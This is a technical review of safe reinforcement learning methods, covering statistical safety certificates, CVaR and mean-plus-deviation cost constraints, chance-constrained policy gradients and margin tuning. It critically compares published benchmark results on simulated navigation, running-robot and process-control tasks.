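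5. It converts the share of starting states that pass into a lower bound on the probability of safety.

Step 3 is conformal prediction. If each episode has a single error score, the program sorts the 1,000 scores and uses the 901st smallest as the margin. A new episode's score is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 ranks, so it falls within the margin with at least 90% probability. This guarantee holds for any environment and network, but a poor network produces a wide margin, so few starting states pass.

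An episode has an error at every step, and Ma and colleagues handle this in two ways. One weights the error at each step and uses the largest result as the episode's score. The other gives each step its own margin and divides the 10% allowance equally among the steps. With 1,000 calibration episodes, the second approach can cover at most 100 steps, because with more steps each margin would have to be larger than any recorded error.

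Let v be the share of the N starting states that pass, α the allowance for forecast errors and δ the allowance for an unrepresentative sample of starting states. The lower bound on the probability of safety is

(v − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N))) · (1 − α)(1 − δ).

With α = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and N = 2,000, as in the experiments, the bound is 83% even if every starting state passes, so these settings can't show that a policy meets a 95% requirement.

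#### Assumptions and results

The theorem assumes that the forecast margin is reliable for every starting state. Standard conformal prediction guarantees this only on average over starting states, so the 10% of episodes outside the margin could all begin in the same few states. With only the average guarantee, the designer has to subtract α instead of multiplying by 1 − α. If every starting state passes, this gives 97% − 10% = 87%. That figure has 95% confidence in the sample of starting states and takes the 90% coverage as exact. The published formula gives a lower figure in that case, so the stronger assumption doesn't make the certificate too high, but it can when many starting states fail.

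The method also assumes a deterministic policy, a fixed number of steps and full knowledge of the state. Ma and colleagues describe removing the last assumption as the most important open problem.

They also used the certificate during training by adding a differentiable version of the safety check to the policy's loss. They tested the resulting policies in seven settings that involved balancing a pole on a cart, following a lane, flying a drone and navigating around hazards. On the pole task, the comparison methods had no useful guarantee beyond 20 steps, while the new method's guarantee held with high probability for at least 50 steps, or 2.5 seconds at 0.05 seconds per step.

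Counting violations can give a stronger result than the conformal method from the same data when judging a finished policy. If none of the 1,000 calibration episodes contains a violation, the binomial bound shows with 95% confidence that the policy is safe in at least 99.7% of episodes of that length. The conformal method is more useful for finding starting states from which the forecast comes too close to danger, and for training a policy to avoid such situations.

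### A certificate for new environments

The bounds above apply to the environment, or mix of environments, used in the test. In *High Confidence Generalization for Reinforcement Learning*, Kostas, Chandak and colleagues (2021) address policies that must work in environments not used for training. They assume that the training and future environments are independent draws from the same distribution.

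The designer trains the policy on some of the available environments and keeps the others for a safety test. The algorithm returns the policy if a confidence bound computed from the held-out environments meets the safety requirement, and otherwise returns no policy. This limits the probability of returning an unsafe policy to a chosen level, such as 5%. Any training method can be used, because the guarantee comes from the test. But the limit no longer holds if the designer retrains a failed policy and tests it again on the same held-out environments.

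The number of environments matters more than the number of episodes. If the robot will work in many warehouses, thousands of episodes in one warehouse give a sample of only one warehouse. One violation-free episode in each of 59 held-out warehouses is evidence that the violation rate is below 5% for a random episode in a random new warehouse.

The guarantee also depends on how the designer defines safety. Suppose the mean cost across warehouses must be at most 25, costs range from 0 to 100, and the designer runs one episode in each of 200 held-out warehouses. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the error of an average of bounded quantities, adds a margin of 100 × √(ln 20/400), or about 8.7. Route B, with a mean cost of 10, would usually pass, although it goes over budget in one episode out of ten.

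Even a limit on the violation rate applies only to the average over warehouses. A rate of 5% could mean that the robot occasionally goes over budget in every warehouse, or that it always does so in one warehouse out of 20. A designer who needs every warehouse to be safe has to run enough episodes in each one to judge it separately.

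## What tests of trained policies have found

WCSAC, which limits the Gaussian CVaR of the cost, did well in its inventors' first tests, on a task with a single hazard. Results on harder tasks have been mixed, and some methods that penalize only the mean cost have done as well or better.

### One hazard that never moves

Yang and colleagues tested WCSAC on two simulated tasks in which a small robot drives to a goal and incurs a cost of 1 for each step it spends in a hazard area. In StaticEnv, the goal and the single hazard never move. DynamicEnv has several hazards, and its layout changes every episode. The cost budget was 15 for an episode of up to 1,000 steps. The baselines were soft actor-critic (SAC), which ignores cost, and CPO and SAC-Lagrangian, which limit the mean cost. Yang and colleagues trained each method three times and ran each StaticEnv policy for 100 test episodes.

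| Method | Weight on σ | Mean cost | CVaR at level 0.1 | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | No constraint | 21.7 | 56.5 | 0.97 |
| CPO | 0 | 16.3 | 58.3 | 0.84 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 0 | 14.3 | 141.8 | 0.27 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.9 | 0.19 | 4.2 | 31.4 | 0.56 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.5 | 0.80 | 1.8 | 17.9 | 0.19 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.1 | 1.755 | 1.4 | 14.3 | −0.43 |

SAC-Lagrangian kept its mean cost within budget, but its worst tenth of episodes had more than twice the cost of unconstrained SAC's worst tenth. Those episodes accounted for 99% of SAC-Lagrangian's total cost. WCSAC's cost tail shrank as the weight on σ rose. Each version of WCSAC kept CVaR within budget at the level α it was trained for, but only the version trained at α = 0.1 kept CVaR within budget at level 0.1.

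The cautious policies lost little return. A random policy scored −20.1, so a robot scoring −0.43 still reaches the goal. The robot drove straight through the hazard under SAC and steered around it under WCSAC at α = 0.1.

These figures pool 300 episodes from three policies, so the worst 30 could all come from one bad training run. SAC-Lagrangian's 141.8 might describe one policy that fails in 30% of its episodes or three that each fail in 10%. WCSAC is only 0.7 below the budget, which is a thin margin for three training runs. For DynamicEnv, Yang and colleagues reported costs during training but no tail costs for the final policies.

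### Gaussian and quantile critics

In the longer version of their work, Yang and colleagues compared the Gaussian critic with a quantile critic. They trained policies with each critic ten times on three tasks and ran 100 test episodes per policy. PointGoal has several hazards and a fragile vase. In CarButton, a car has to press the correct button while avoiding hazards and moving obstacles. The table shows the results at α = 0.5, where the constraint applies to the worst half of episodes.

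| Task | Budget | Critic | Mean cost | CVaR at level 0.5 | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StaticEnv | 8 | Gaussian | 6.2 | 7.3 | 0.66 |
| | | Quantile | 5.1 | 7.2 | 0.40 |
| PointGoal | 25 | Gaussian | 37.2 | 38.3 | 19.5 |
| | | Quantile | 20.8 | 22.6 | 9.2 |
| CarButton | 25 | Gaussian | 58.5 | 63.0 | 7.1 |
| | | Quantile | 16.0 | 20.1 | 0.6 |

The quantile critic met the constraint on all three tasks, and the Gaussian critic met it only on the simplest. Meeting the constraint greatly reduced return, however, and in CarButton the policy trained with the quantile critic got almost none.

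Yang and colleagues point out that the costs in PointGoal and CarButton were not Gaussian, and they take this as a reason to prefer the quantile critic. But the non-Gaussian shape can explain only a small part of the failure. At α = 0.5 the Gaussian coefficient is 0.80 and the worst-case coefficient is 1, so if the critic's mean and standard deviation are correct, the Gaussian formula can underestimate CVaR by at most 0.2 standard deviations. In these tests even the mean cost was far over budget.

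The results at α = 1 support this reading. That setting removes σ from the constraint and makes the Gaussian version equivalent to SAC-Lagrangian. The Gaussian version's mean cost was still 40.4 in PointGoal and 65.0 in CarButton, compared with 23.4 and 24.0 for the quantile version. The Gaussian version's multiplier settled at a low value early in training, and Yang and colleagues infer that the critic's estimates made an unsafe policy look safe. They suggest that learning quantiles helps the policy explore and keeps the critic from overfitting, but they did not test this explanation.

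#### A game with two clusters of costs

Yang and colleagues also built a small game to study the effect of the cost distribution's shape. A spy goes on up to 100 missions and chooses how much risk to take on each. Riskier missions yield more information, which is the reward, but leave more traces, which are the cost. In one version, every spy completes all 100 missions, so the total cost is close to Gaussian, and both critics kept CVaR within budget. In the other, a spy who has gathered too little information after five missions has to retire, which splits the total costs into a low cluster and a high one. The quantile critic met the budget at every risk level, but the Gaussian critic exceeded it at levels below about 0.7, and the excess grew as the level fell.

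Even here, the Gaussian shape may not be the cause. With two tight clusters, the Gaussian formula at α = 0.1 underestimates CVaR only if fewer than about 25% of episodes are in the high-cost cluster. Under the game's published reward rule, at least 77% of spies pass the check after five missions, whatever the policy, so with the correct mean and standard deviation the formula would have overestimated CVaR and made the policy too cautious. The critic's estimates were therefore probably wrong, perhaps because its Wasserstein loss can make the estimated standard deviation too small.

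### Tests of WCSAC by other groups

McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, measured WCSAC's tail costs on shortened versions of two navigation tasks, with 400 steps per episode and a budget of 10. They trained each method ten times and ran 100 test episodes per policy. Their WCSAC used several quantile critics and a form of CVaR that is easier to optimize, so the results are evidence about CVaR constraints rather than about the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation.

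| Task | Method | Return | Mean cost | CVaR at level 0.5 | CVaR at level 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 35.1 | 15.5 | 25.4 | 31.0 |
| | WCSAC, α = 0.5 | 33.8 | 5.0 | 8.7 | 11.9 |
| | WCSAC, α = 0.25 | 32.1 | 3.9 | 7.2 | 10.6 |
| PointButton1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 14.6 | 19.7 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| | WCSAC, α = 0.5 | 14.2 | 6.7 | 11.9 | 16.5 |
| | WCSAC, α = 0.25 | 10.1 | 4.7 | 8.3 | 11.4 |

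On PointGoal1, WCSAC at α = 0.25 cut the cost of the worst quarter of episodes by two-thirds and lost only 9% of the return. But it narrowly failed to meet its constraint, as it did in three of the four cases in the table. The results depended heavily on how the program computed CVaR. With the original method of averaging sampled quantiles, WCSAC at α = 0.5 had a CVaR of 14.3 on PointGoal1 and 25.8 on PointButton1.

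#### Getting stuck before finding the safe route

McCarthy and colleagues also used a maze with a choice much like the one between Route A and Route B. A short path costs 2, or 20 if a hidden guard is present. A long path always costs 4, and the budget is 5. If the guard appears in 10% of episodes, the short path has a mean cost of 3.8, slightly below the long path's cost.

SAC-Lagrangian took the short path in every training run. WCSAC at α = 0.05 should have taken the long path, but it learned to in only three of ten runs. When the guard was present in 15% of episodes, it learned to in six. McCarthy and colleagues report that a cautious policy can get stuck and take neither path, which they attribute to too little exploration. So even when a constraint correctly favors the safe route, training can fail because the learner never finds that route.

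ORAC, proposed as a remedy, changes how the program collects data. It trains several critics and measures how far they disagree. To choose exploratory actions, it adds a multiple of the standard deviation across critics to the reward estimate and subtracts a multiple of it from the cost estimate, so that the robot tries actions whose results are uncertain. The policy still trains on the ordinary CVaR penalty. ORAC found the long path in eight runs out of ten with the rarer guard and in all ten with the more frequent one. On the navigation tasks, its results were close to WCSAC's. On PointButton1, it met the α = 0.5 constraint with a CVaR of 9.6 but missed the α = 0.25 constraint with a CVaR of 12.7.

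A third test, in a simulated building with random power cuts, set a budget of 720 for discomfort over a month. The CVaR of discomfort at level 0.05 was 700 for WCSAC and 861 for SAC-Lagrangian, but WCSAC's reward was lower, at −1,418 compared with −606.

Keswani and colleagues tested a quantile version of WCSAC alongside other algorithms on ten tasks, with five training runs each. The WCSAC version's mean cost was within the budget of 25 on nine of the tasks. On PointGoal1, it had the lowest mean cost of the six methods, 3.2, but also the lowest return, 5.5, while the others had returns between 11 and 23. The comparison does not report tail costs, so it does not show whether any of these policies was tail-safe.

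### The tails of five standard algorithms

Tetteh and Fleming asked how bad the worst episodes are when an algorithm limits only the mean. They tested five such algorithms on three navigation tasks, with 1,000 steps per episode and a budget of 25. They ran each final policy for 100 episodes, each with a new layout and no randomness in the choice of actions.

| Task | Algorithm | Training runs | Return | Mean cost | CVaR at level 0.1 |
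|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| | FOCOPS | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| | PPO-Lagrangian | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| | CPO | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 |
| | SAC-Lagrangian | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 |
| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 |
| | TRPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 |

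In the worst tenth of episodes, the cost was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. On PointGoal2, SAC-Lagrangian earned no reward but still had the largest cost tail, which accounted for about 89% of its total cost, so a policy can fail at its task and still be unsafe.

Only CPO kept its mean cost within budget, so it alone illustrates the danger of a policy that is safe on average. The other eight entries exceeded the budget even on average, which shows that these algorithms often fail to enforce their own constraint on such tasks, a different problem from choosing the wrong one.

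### Stricter constraints on the same tasks

Tetteh and Fleming then tried four kinds of stricter constraint on PointGoal1 and PointButton1, in 38 training runs with a different configuration in each:

- **Predicting danger (13 runs).** A critic estimates whether the robot can still avoid a violation, and the algorithm uses this estimate to decide when to put safety ahead of return.
- **Showing the robot its budget (4 runs).** The state includes the share of the budget that remains, and the robot receives a penalty instead of a reward once it has overspent.
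- **A multiplier driven by the tail (12 runs).** The algorithm adjusts λ using either the CVaR or the mean plus k standard deviations of the ten most recent episode costs.
- **A quantile critic (9 runs).** The policy pays a penalty for the predicted CVaR of each action.

None of the configurations tested after training was tail-safe. As the penalties grew stronger, the return on PointGoal1 fell toward zero, but CVaR at level 0.1 stayed above about 130 and often rose. On PointButton1, the runs with a tail-driven multiplier or a quantile critic had returns near zero and CVaR between 200 and 420.

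The multiplier based on the mean plus k standard deviations is the closest of these to the constraint μ + kσ ≤ d. However, the standard deviation affects only the size of λ, and the policy's penalty is still λ times its mean cost.

In the warehouse example, this would favor the wrong route. At k = 1, Route B scores 40 against a budget of 25, so λ rises. The penalty is 10λ for Route B and 20λ for Route A, so each increase in λ makes Route A less attractive relative to Route B. If the robot can stand still at no cost, it eventually does so and never switches to Route A. A designer who wants the policy to avoid variable costs has to include σ in the policy's own loss.

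This flaw can't explain all the failures, because the quantile critic also failed, even though it did penalize the policy for its tail. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the hazards may lie where the robot has to go, so a penalty can't discourage dangerous actions without also discouraging useful ones.

### Gaussian WCSAC on running robots

The results were better for four simulated running robots: HalfCheetah, Walker2d, Hopper and Ant. Each step above a speed limit adds 1 to the cost, and the budget is again 25. Tetteh and Fleming tested their own version of WCSAC with a Gaussian critic, α = 0.1 and λ fixed at 5. They compared it with their adaptation of ORAC, OQ-SAC, which uses quantile critics and a fixed λ set separately for each task. The table gives CVaR at level 0.1, then the return, each averaged over three training runs (five for OQ-SAC on Walker2d).

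| Robot | Gaussian WCSAC | OQ-SAC | SAC-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0; 2,756 | 0; 2,868 | 597; 3,255 |
| Ant | 4.5; −683 | 0.9; 2,656 | 6.1; 2,909 |
| Walker2d | 34.3; 481 | 10.7; 1,617 | 6.8; 1,273 |
| Hopper | 179.8; 1,016 | 1.0; 877 | 97; 1,164 |

Gaussian WCSAC was tail-safe in every run on HalfCheetah and Ant, but only the HalfCheetah result is a real success. The Ant policy was useless, with a return of −683, and a robot that barely runs easily stays below a speed limit. On Hopper, the average CVaR was seven times the budget and varied widely between runs. OQ-SAC was tail-safe in every run except one on Walker2d, where its CVaR was 28.3. It was never tail-safe on the four navigation tasks where Tetteh and Fleming also tried it.

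The WCSAC failures are weak evidence against the original algorithm, which raises λ when its estimate of CVaR exceeds the budget. The tests fixed λ, so the budget had no effect on training and the penalty did not grow when a policy was unsafe. On Hopper, WCSAC's λ was also only 5, a sixth of OQ-SAC's. A fairer test would have tuned λ for both algorithms or let WCSAC adjust it.

The Gaussian critic may not have caused the collapse on Ant either. When Tetteh and Fleming let OQ-SAC adjust λ during one Ant run, its final return was −628. Keswani and colleagues' quantile version of WCSAC had a return of 2,846 on Ant, with a mean cost of 10.6.

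### Simpler methods that also worked

Tetteh and Fleming removed parts of OQ-SAC to find out which ones mattered. A variant that penalized only the mean cost was tail-safe in all three runs on both HalfCheetah and Hopper, and its average return on Hopper was 1,246, compared with 877 for the full method. Another variant, which kept the CVaR penalty but dropped the optimistic exploration, was also tail-safe on both tasks. They did not test a version with both parts removed.

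Training with a stricter mean-cost budget also made some policies tail-safe. Tetteh and Fleming trained SAC-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian with budgets of 25, 10 and 5 and tested them against the original budget of 25. SAC-Lagrangian became tail-safe on HalfCheetah with a training budget of 10, where its return was 1,693, and on Hopper with a budget of 5, where its return was 1,000. PPO-Lagrangian became tail-safe on Hopper with a budget of 5, but none of the three budgets made it tail-safe on HalfCheetah. Each result comes from a single training run.

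A limit on the mean cost can be enough to control the tail. Costs are never negative, so the worst tenth of episodes can't have a higher total cost than all episodes together. CVaR at level 0.1 is therefore at most ten times the mean, and any policy with a mean cost of 2.5 or less keeps its CVaR within a budget of 25. OQ-SAC's mean cost was between 0 and 2.4 on the four running tasks, low enough to meet that budget whether or not the algorithm measures the tail.

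This approach works only if the robot can do its task at almost no safety cost. A runner can stay just below the speed limit and lose little return. In the warehouse, a mean budget of 2.5 would rule out both routes, even though Route A never exceeds the original budget. A stricter mean budget is still worth trying first, because it needs no variance estimate and will quickly show whether the task has a safe, low-cost solution.

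### When safe episodes are also successful

Tetteh and Fleming attribute the difference between the two groups of tasks to how often a policy produces episodes that are both within budget and high in return. They ran OQ-SAC policies for 200 episodes each. All HalfCheetah episodes and 99.5% of Walker2d episodes were within budget, and these safe episodes had a median return of about 2,900 on each task. On PointGoal2, the safe episodes earned almost no return. On PointButton1, some safe episodes earned a high return, but they made up only 7% of the total.

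The size of the original cost tail did not reliably predict whether it could be controlled. With a SAC-Lagrangian policy on HalfCheetah, 85 of 200 episodes had costs above ten times the budget, compared with six of 200 on PointButton1. But the HalfCheetah costs fell into separate low and high clusters, while those on PointButton1 were spread out.

Tetteh and Fleming looked for the same pattern within one task by varying the number of hazards in PointGoal1. They trained one OQ-SAC policy for each number and left all other settings unchanged.

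| Hazards | Return | Episodes within budget | CVaR at level 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 82.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 397.2 |

The cost tail generally grew with the number of hazards, but no policy was tail-safe, even with one hazard. The one-hazard policy kept 90% of its episodes within budget and earned a return of 28 in them, but its worst 10% had an average cost of 41. The two-hazard policy stayed within budget most often because it had learned almost nothing, and the episodes that exceeded the budget had very high costs.

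This explanation is partly circular. If the ten worst of 100 episodes average 25 or less, at least one of them must be within budget, so at least 91 of the 100 are. A tail-safe policy with a high return therefore has frequent safe episodes by definition, and most of them usually have high returns. The explanation would be more useful if the share of safe, successful episodes early in training predicted which tasks have a controllable tail. Tetteh and Fleming did not test this, and they describe the pattern as an association. They controlled the tail only on running tasks and failed only on navigation tasks, so other differences between running and navigation could be the cause.

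### How much weight the results can bear

Showing that a policy is unsafe takes far fewer test episodes than showing that it is safe. The large tail violations are therefore solid findings, but 100 episodes are too few to establish a very low violation rate.

The number of training runs also limits what these tests can show. If all three policies from a training method pass, the 95% upper confidence bound on the method's failure rate is 63%, and if all ten out of ten pass, it is still 26%. Being safe on every seed therefore supports the claim that a method can produce a safe policy on that task, but not that it reliably will.

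Comparisons between studies are even less reliable. With the same budget of 25, SAC-Lagrangian's mean cost on PointGoal1 was 48 in Tetteh and Fleming's tests, 40 in Yang and colleagues' and 20 in Keswani and colleagues'. Its returns were 25, 23 and 15, respectively. Differences in software, training time and settings can thus matter as much as differences between algorithms. They may also explain why McCarthy and colleagues came close to controlling the tail of the cost distribution on PointGoal1 when Tetteh and Fleming did not. McCarthy and colleagues trained for five times as many steps, used shorter episodes and measured the worst quarter of episodes instead of the worst tenth.

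None of these tests compared a policy's violation rate with the rate that its value of k is supposed to guarantee. Such a comparison would need policies that satisfy μ + kσ ≤ d for several values of k, with enough test episodes to measure the violation rate at each one. All the tests also took place in simulation, with one kind of cost at a time, so they can't show how often a real robot would go over budget.

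## When another safety requirement fits better

A mean-plus-deviation constraint limits the probability of high cost only indirectly, through Cantelli's inequality or the assumption that costs are normally distributed. Other methods train on the probability itself, on the worst episodes, or on a risk measure that treats large costs differently. They avoid some of the weaknesses of μ + kσ, but most need more data, a model of the environment, or repeated training.

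### Training on the probability itself

The most direct approach is to optimize the requirement as stated:

maximize J(π) subject to P(the episode is safe) ≥ 1 − ε.

Let G be 1 for a safe episode and 0 for an unsafe one. The probability of safety is the expected value of G, so the ordinary policy gradient formula applies with G in place of the return:

∇P(safe) = E[G · Σ ∇log π(a | s)].

*Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Subramanian and Paternain, 2023) derives this gradient for episodes that must stay inside a safe set of states at every step. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) extends it to any bounded function of an episode, such as whether the total cost stays within budget.

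A penalty on the mean cost favors Route B, but the parcel robot exceeds the budget of 25 with probability 0.1 on Route B and never on Route A. If it takes Route B with probability p and Route A otherwise, it stays within budget with probability 1 − 0.1p. Following the gradient of this probability therefore moves the robot toward Route A. The designer doesn't need to choose k, the weight on the standard deviation, or assume a shape for the cost distribution.

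The drawback is a sparse learning signal. An unsafe episode contributes nothing to the basic estimate because G is 0, so a policy that nearly always fails learns very slowly. If only 1% of episodes are unsafe, a batch of 50 contains no unsafe episodes about 61% of the time, and such a batch gives no information about which actions are dangerous.

Chen and colleagues therefore offer a second estimate, which replaces G at each step with the estimated probability of staying safe from then on, or with 0 if the episode is already unsafe. The policy can then still learn from the first 79 steps of an episode that fails at step 80. In a navigation task, this version converged faster and varied less between training runs. The probability estimate in that task was a simple function of the distance to the nearest obstacle, with two learned parameters. Other tasks may need a full critic, which would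 introduce its own errors.

#### Comparison with a limit on expected cost

A designer can also keep the probability of an unsafe episode at or below ε with an ordinary expected-cost constraint, by counting unsafe steps and requiring the expected count per episode to be at most ε. This works because the probability of at least one unsafe step can't exceed the expected number of unsafe steps. But the constraint can be much stricter than necessary. If at least 95% of episodes must be safe and every unsafe episode contains 100 unsafe steps, the constraint allows only 0.05% of episodes to be unsafe instead of 5%.

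Chen and colleagues prove that the return lost this way is at most about λε. Here λ is the best multiplier for the expected-cost problem, and cost is the share of unsafe steps. The loss is therefore small when safety is easy to achieve. The proof assumes that the network can represent any policy.

One experiment compared the two kinds of constraint in LunarLander, with a speed limit that had to hold throughout at least 95% of episodes. Each method was trained ten times, and each policy was tested for 200 episodes.

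| Constraint | Episodes that kept to the speed limit |
|---|---|
| None | 84.3% |
| Expected cost | 89.0% |
| Probability, basic gradient | 93.3% |
| Probability, with estimated future safety | 95.3% |

The last method's return was close to that of the unconstrained policies. However, a policy that satisfied the strict expected-cost constraint would have been safe in at least 95% of episodes. Since the result was 89%, either the comparison used a looser limit or training failed to meet the strict one, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the formula. Individual policies could also be below 95% even though the average was 95.3%.

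Chen and colleagues prove that the safety probability, averaged over all the policies produced during training, eventually reaches the required level. The final policy can still fall below that level, so the designer has to test it.

### Staying safe during training

Mestres and colleagues want every policy produced along the way to be safe, too. Let V be the violation rate minus its limit, so V ≤ 0 means that the policy meets the requirement. Their algorithm, RSGF-RL, starts from the update that would most improve the return and finds the closest change ξ to the policy parameters that satisfies

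αV + ∇V · ξ + (β/2)‖ξ‖² ≤ 0,

where α and β are positive constants. While the policy is well within the limit, V is negative and the update may raise the violation rate a little. Once the policy reaches the limit, any update has to lower the rate. With exact values and small enough steps, a policy that starts safe stays safe.

In practice the learner has only estimates. Mestres and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the violation during training stays below a margin that depends on the bias of the estimates and the number of episodes per update. The formula requires about 200,000 episodes per update to estimate a violation rate with a 5% limit to within one percentage point throughout 1,000 updates, with 95% confidence overall. Estimating the gradient requires even more episodes, because the number needed grows with the number of network parameters.

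#### Trials on a humanoid and a drone

Mestres and colleagues found that the direct probability constraint tended to stall learning, possibly because the signal was so sparse. For the robot trials, they switched to an expected-cost constraint that penalizes each unsafe step and adds a small penalty near the edge of the safe set.

Without discounting, this constraint would guarantee the stated probability. But Mestres and colleagues discounted the cost at γ = 0.99, so in a 500-step humanoid episode, an unsafe last step counts for only 0.7% as much as an unsafe first step. Their formula then limits the violation rate to about 30 times its target. For a target of 10%, the limit is 300%, which guarantees nothing. They acknowledge that their guarantees are loose and that the experiments did not meet the theory's conditions on the number of episodes and step sizes.

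The results are still useful evidence about the update rule. Mestres and colleagues trained a Unitree G1 humanoid in simulation to walk, squat and crawl, with limits on posture and height, and a small Crazyflie drone to fly among moving obstacles. RSGF-RL had far fewer unsafe episodes than ordinary PPO. On the squatting task, it was safer than PPO-Lagrangian at a similar reward, and it was safer and earned more reward than CPO. PPO with a fixed safety penalty did about as well on squatting, but only with the right penalty weight, which depended heavily on the task.

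The policies then worked on the real humanoid and drone without further training. Mestres and colleagues present these as demonstrations and do not give violation rates over repeated hardware trials.

### Computing the probability from a model

When every trial wears out a real machine, even a few hundred training episodes may be too many. A learned model can estimate the probability of safety before the robot moves. Polymenakos, Abate and Roberts (2017), in *Safe Policy Search Using Gaussian Process Models*, fit a Gaussian process to recorded data and use it to predict a Gaussian distribution for the state at each future step. The probability q that a step is safe is the share of that distribution inside the safe set. They multiply these shares to estimate the probability that the whole episode is safe:

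Q = q₁ × q₂ × … × q_T.

The model supplies exact gradients of this estimate, so the program can improve the policy without running it. The program maximizes the expected return plus a weight ξ times Q, then lets the policy control the real system only if Q exceeds a threshold, such as 90%. It raises ξ and tries again if the policy fails this check, and lowers ξ to allow a higher return if the policy passes easily.

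Multiplying the shares treats the steps as independent, so the result can be too high or too low when they aren't. Suppose each of ten steps is safe in 90% of episodes, so Q = 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The true probability that an episode is safe throughout is 90% if the same tenth of episodes is unsafe at every step, but zero if a different tenth is unsafe at each step. Subtracting the ten unsafe probabilities from 1 gives a lower bound that holds in both cases, although here that bound is zero.

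The Gaussian predictions can also be wrong when outcomes form separate clusters, as on Route B. The predicted spread includes the model's uncertainty, so Q combines that uncertainty with chance variation, unlike the ensemble bounds that address only the model's uncertainty.

#### Does training need the probability?

Polymenakos and colleagues tested replacing Q with a simpler safety term during training while keeping the check before each trial. In their task, the program controls one of two cars approaching a junction. They ran each version 32 times, with at most 15 trials per run and a permitted collision risk of 10% per trial.

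| Safety term in training | Trials | Collisions | Collision rate | Runs that found no controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability Q | 327 | 12 | 3.7% | 0 |
| Smooth penalty near danger | 412 | 8 | 1.9% | 0 |
| Logarithm of Q | 166 | 4 | 2.4% | 4 |
| Sum of the step probabilities | 315 | 11 | 3.5% | 6 |

All four versions stayed well below the permitted risk. The smooth penalty, which is not a probability, had the lowest collision rate and a slightly worse driving cost than Q. This suggests that a training objective doesn't have to match the requirement as long as the program checks the requirement separately. By the same reasoning, μ + kσ can be a useful training signal even when its guarantee is worthless.

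The check matters most when the penalty weight is wrong. In a separate comparison, a fixed weight of 1 with no check led to 614 collisions in 720 trials, while a weight of 10 led to 32. The full method, which adjusted the weight automatically, had 30 collisions in 526 trials. Its collision rate was slightly higher than the best fixed weight's, but the designer did not have to find that weight first.

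The method also worked on a simulated swimming robot with limits on its joint angles. With a permitted violation rate of 10%, an average of one in ten training episodes broke a limit. All the experiments were simulations of small problems with eight or fewer state variables.

### Adding a margin and testing it

Process engineers often have a simulator of the plant and several limits that must all hold. They can replace each limit g ≤ 0 with a stricter one,

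g + b ≤ 0,

and choose the margin b by experiment. Petsagkourakis, Sandoval and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Optimization under Uncertainty*, do this in four steps:

1. They train a policy with no margin and simulate many episodes.
2. For each limit and time step, they set a starting margin equal to a high quantile of g minus its mean.
3. They multiply all the margins by a common factor, retrain the policy and simulate 500 new episodes.
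4. They compute the binomial lower bound on the probability that every limit holds. If it is too low, they raise the factor, and if it is higher than necessary, they lower it. They then return to step 3.

If the quantity is Gaussian, the starting margin for the 95% quantile is 1.64σ, the same as under the Gaussian rule. But this margin comes from the simulated distribution, and later steps correct it if it is wrong.

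The training objective subtracts a multiple of max(g + b, 0)² for each limit in each episode. Penalizing individual episodes is important. In the warehouse, cutting the budget for the mean cost from 25 to 15 excluded Route A and kept Route B. With the same margin of 10 applied to each episode, the average penalty is 5² = 25 for Route A and 0.1 × 85² = 722.5 for Route B, so the policy has a strong reason to avoid Route B. (One of the paper's printed formulas adds the penalty to the reward, but it should subtract it.)

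Petsagkourakis and colleagues tested the method on a simulated bioreactor in which cyanobacteria produce a blue pigment. Two limits had to hold throughout 99% of runs, with 99% confidence. Without margins, the policy broke one limit in the middle of the process and the other near the end. With margins, it stayed within both limits, but the final pigment concentration was 8% lower (0.159 instead of 0.172).

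With 500 episodes, one violation brings the lower bound down to about 98.7%, so a policy can reach 99% only if it has no violations. Because the method tests one policy after another, the designer should test the final one again on new episodes. The result also depends on the simulator representing the plant's disturbances and unknown parameters realistically.

### Using more of the data for CVaR

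If severity matters as well as frequency, CVaR is a better fit than a probability. It doesn't require a Gaussian formula, because for any cost X,

CVaR = the smallest value, over all y, of y + E[max(X − y, 0)]/α.

For Route B at α = 0.1, every y between 0 and 100 gives the correct value of 100.

The usual CVaR policy gradient, however, uses only the worst α fraction of episodes, so at α = 0.05 it learns from only five episodes in a batch of 100. The gradient can also vanish. At the same α, a robot that takes Route B more than half the time has a CVaR of 100, because all of its worst 5% of episodes involve forklifts. Taking Route A slightly more often doesn't change the CVaR, so the gradient doesn't move the policy toward Route A.

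Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, use the fact that CVaR is the average of the quantiles in the tail. They work with returns, so the tail contains the lowest values, and maximize

(1 − ω) · CVaR + ω · (average of the quantiles at levels from 0 to α),

with ω between 0 and 1. The two parts are equal, so the objective is still CVaR. But the second part has a gradient that can use every recorded step.

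This works because quantiles have their own Bellman equation, so a quantile critic can learn from good episodes as well as bad ones. The critic then guides the policy.

The best policy for a quantile generally depends on the rewards received so far. Luo and Delage look for policies that depend only on the current state, which are simpler but may not perform as well. In tasks where they could verify that a policy avoided risk, their method substantially outperformed the standard CVaR gradient and consistently beat other existing methods.

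They also describe the limits of three earlier remedies. One samples dangerous situations more often, which requires some control over the environment. Another mixes a cautious policy with an ordinary one, which works mainly when both policies take the same action in most states. The third caps each return at a chosen quantile, so returns above it earn no extra credit, and then divides the capped return among the steps.

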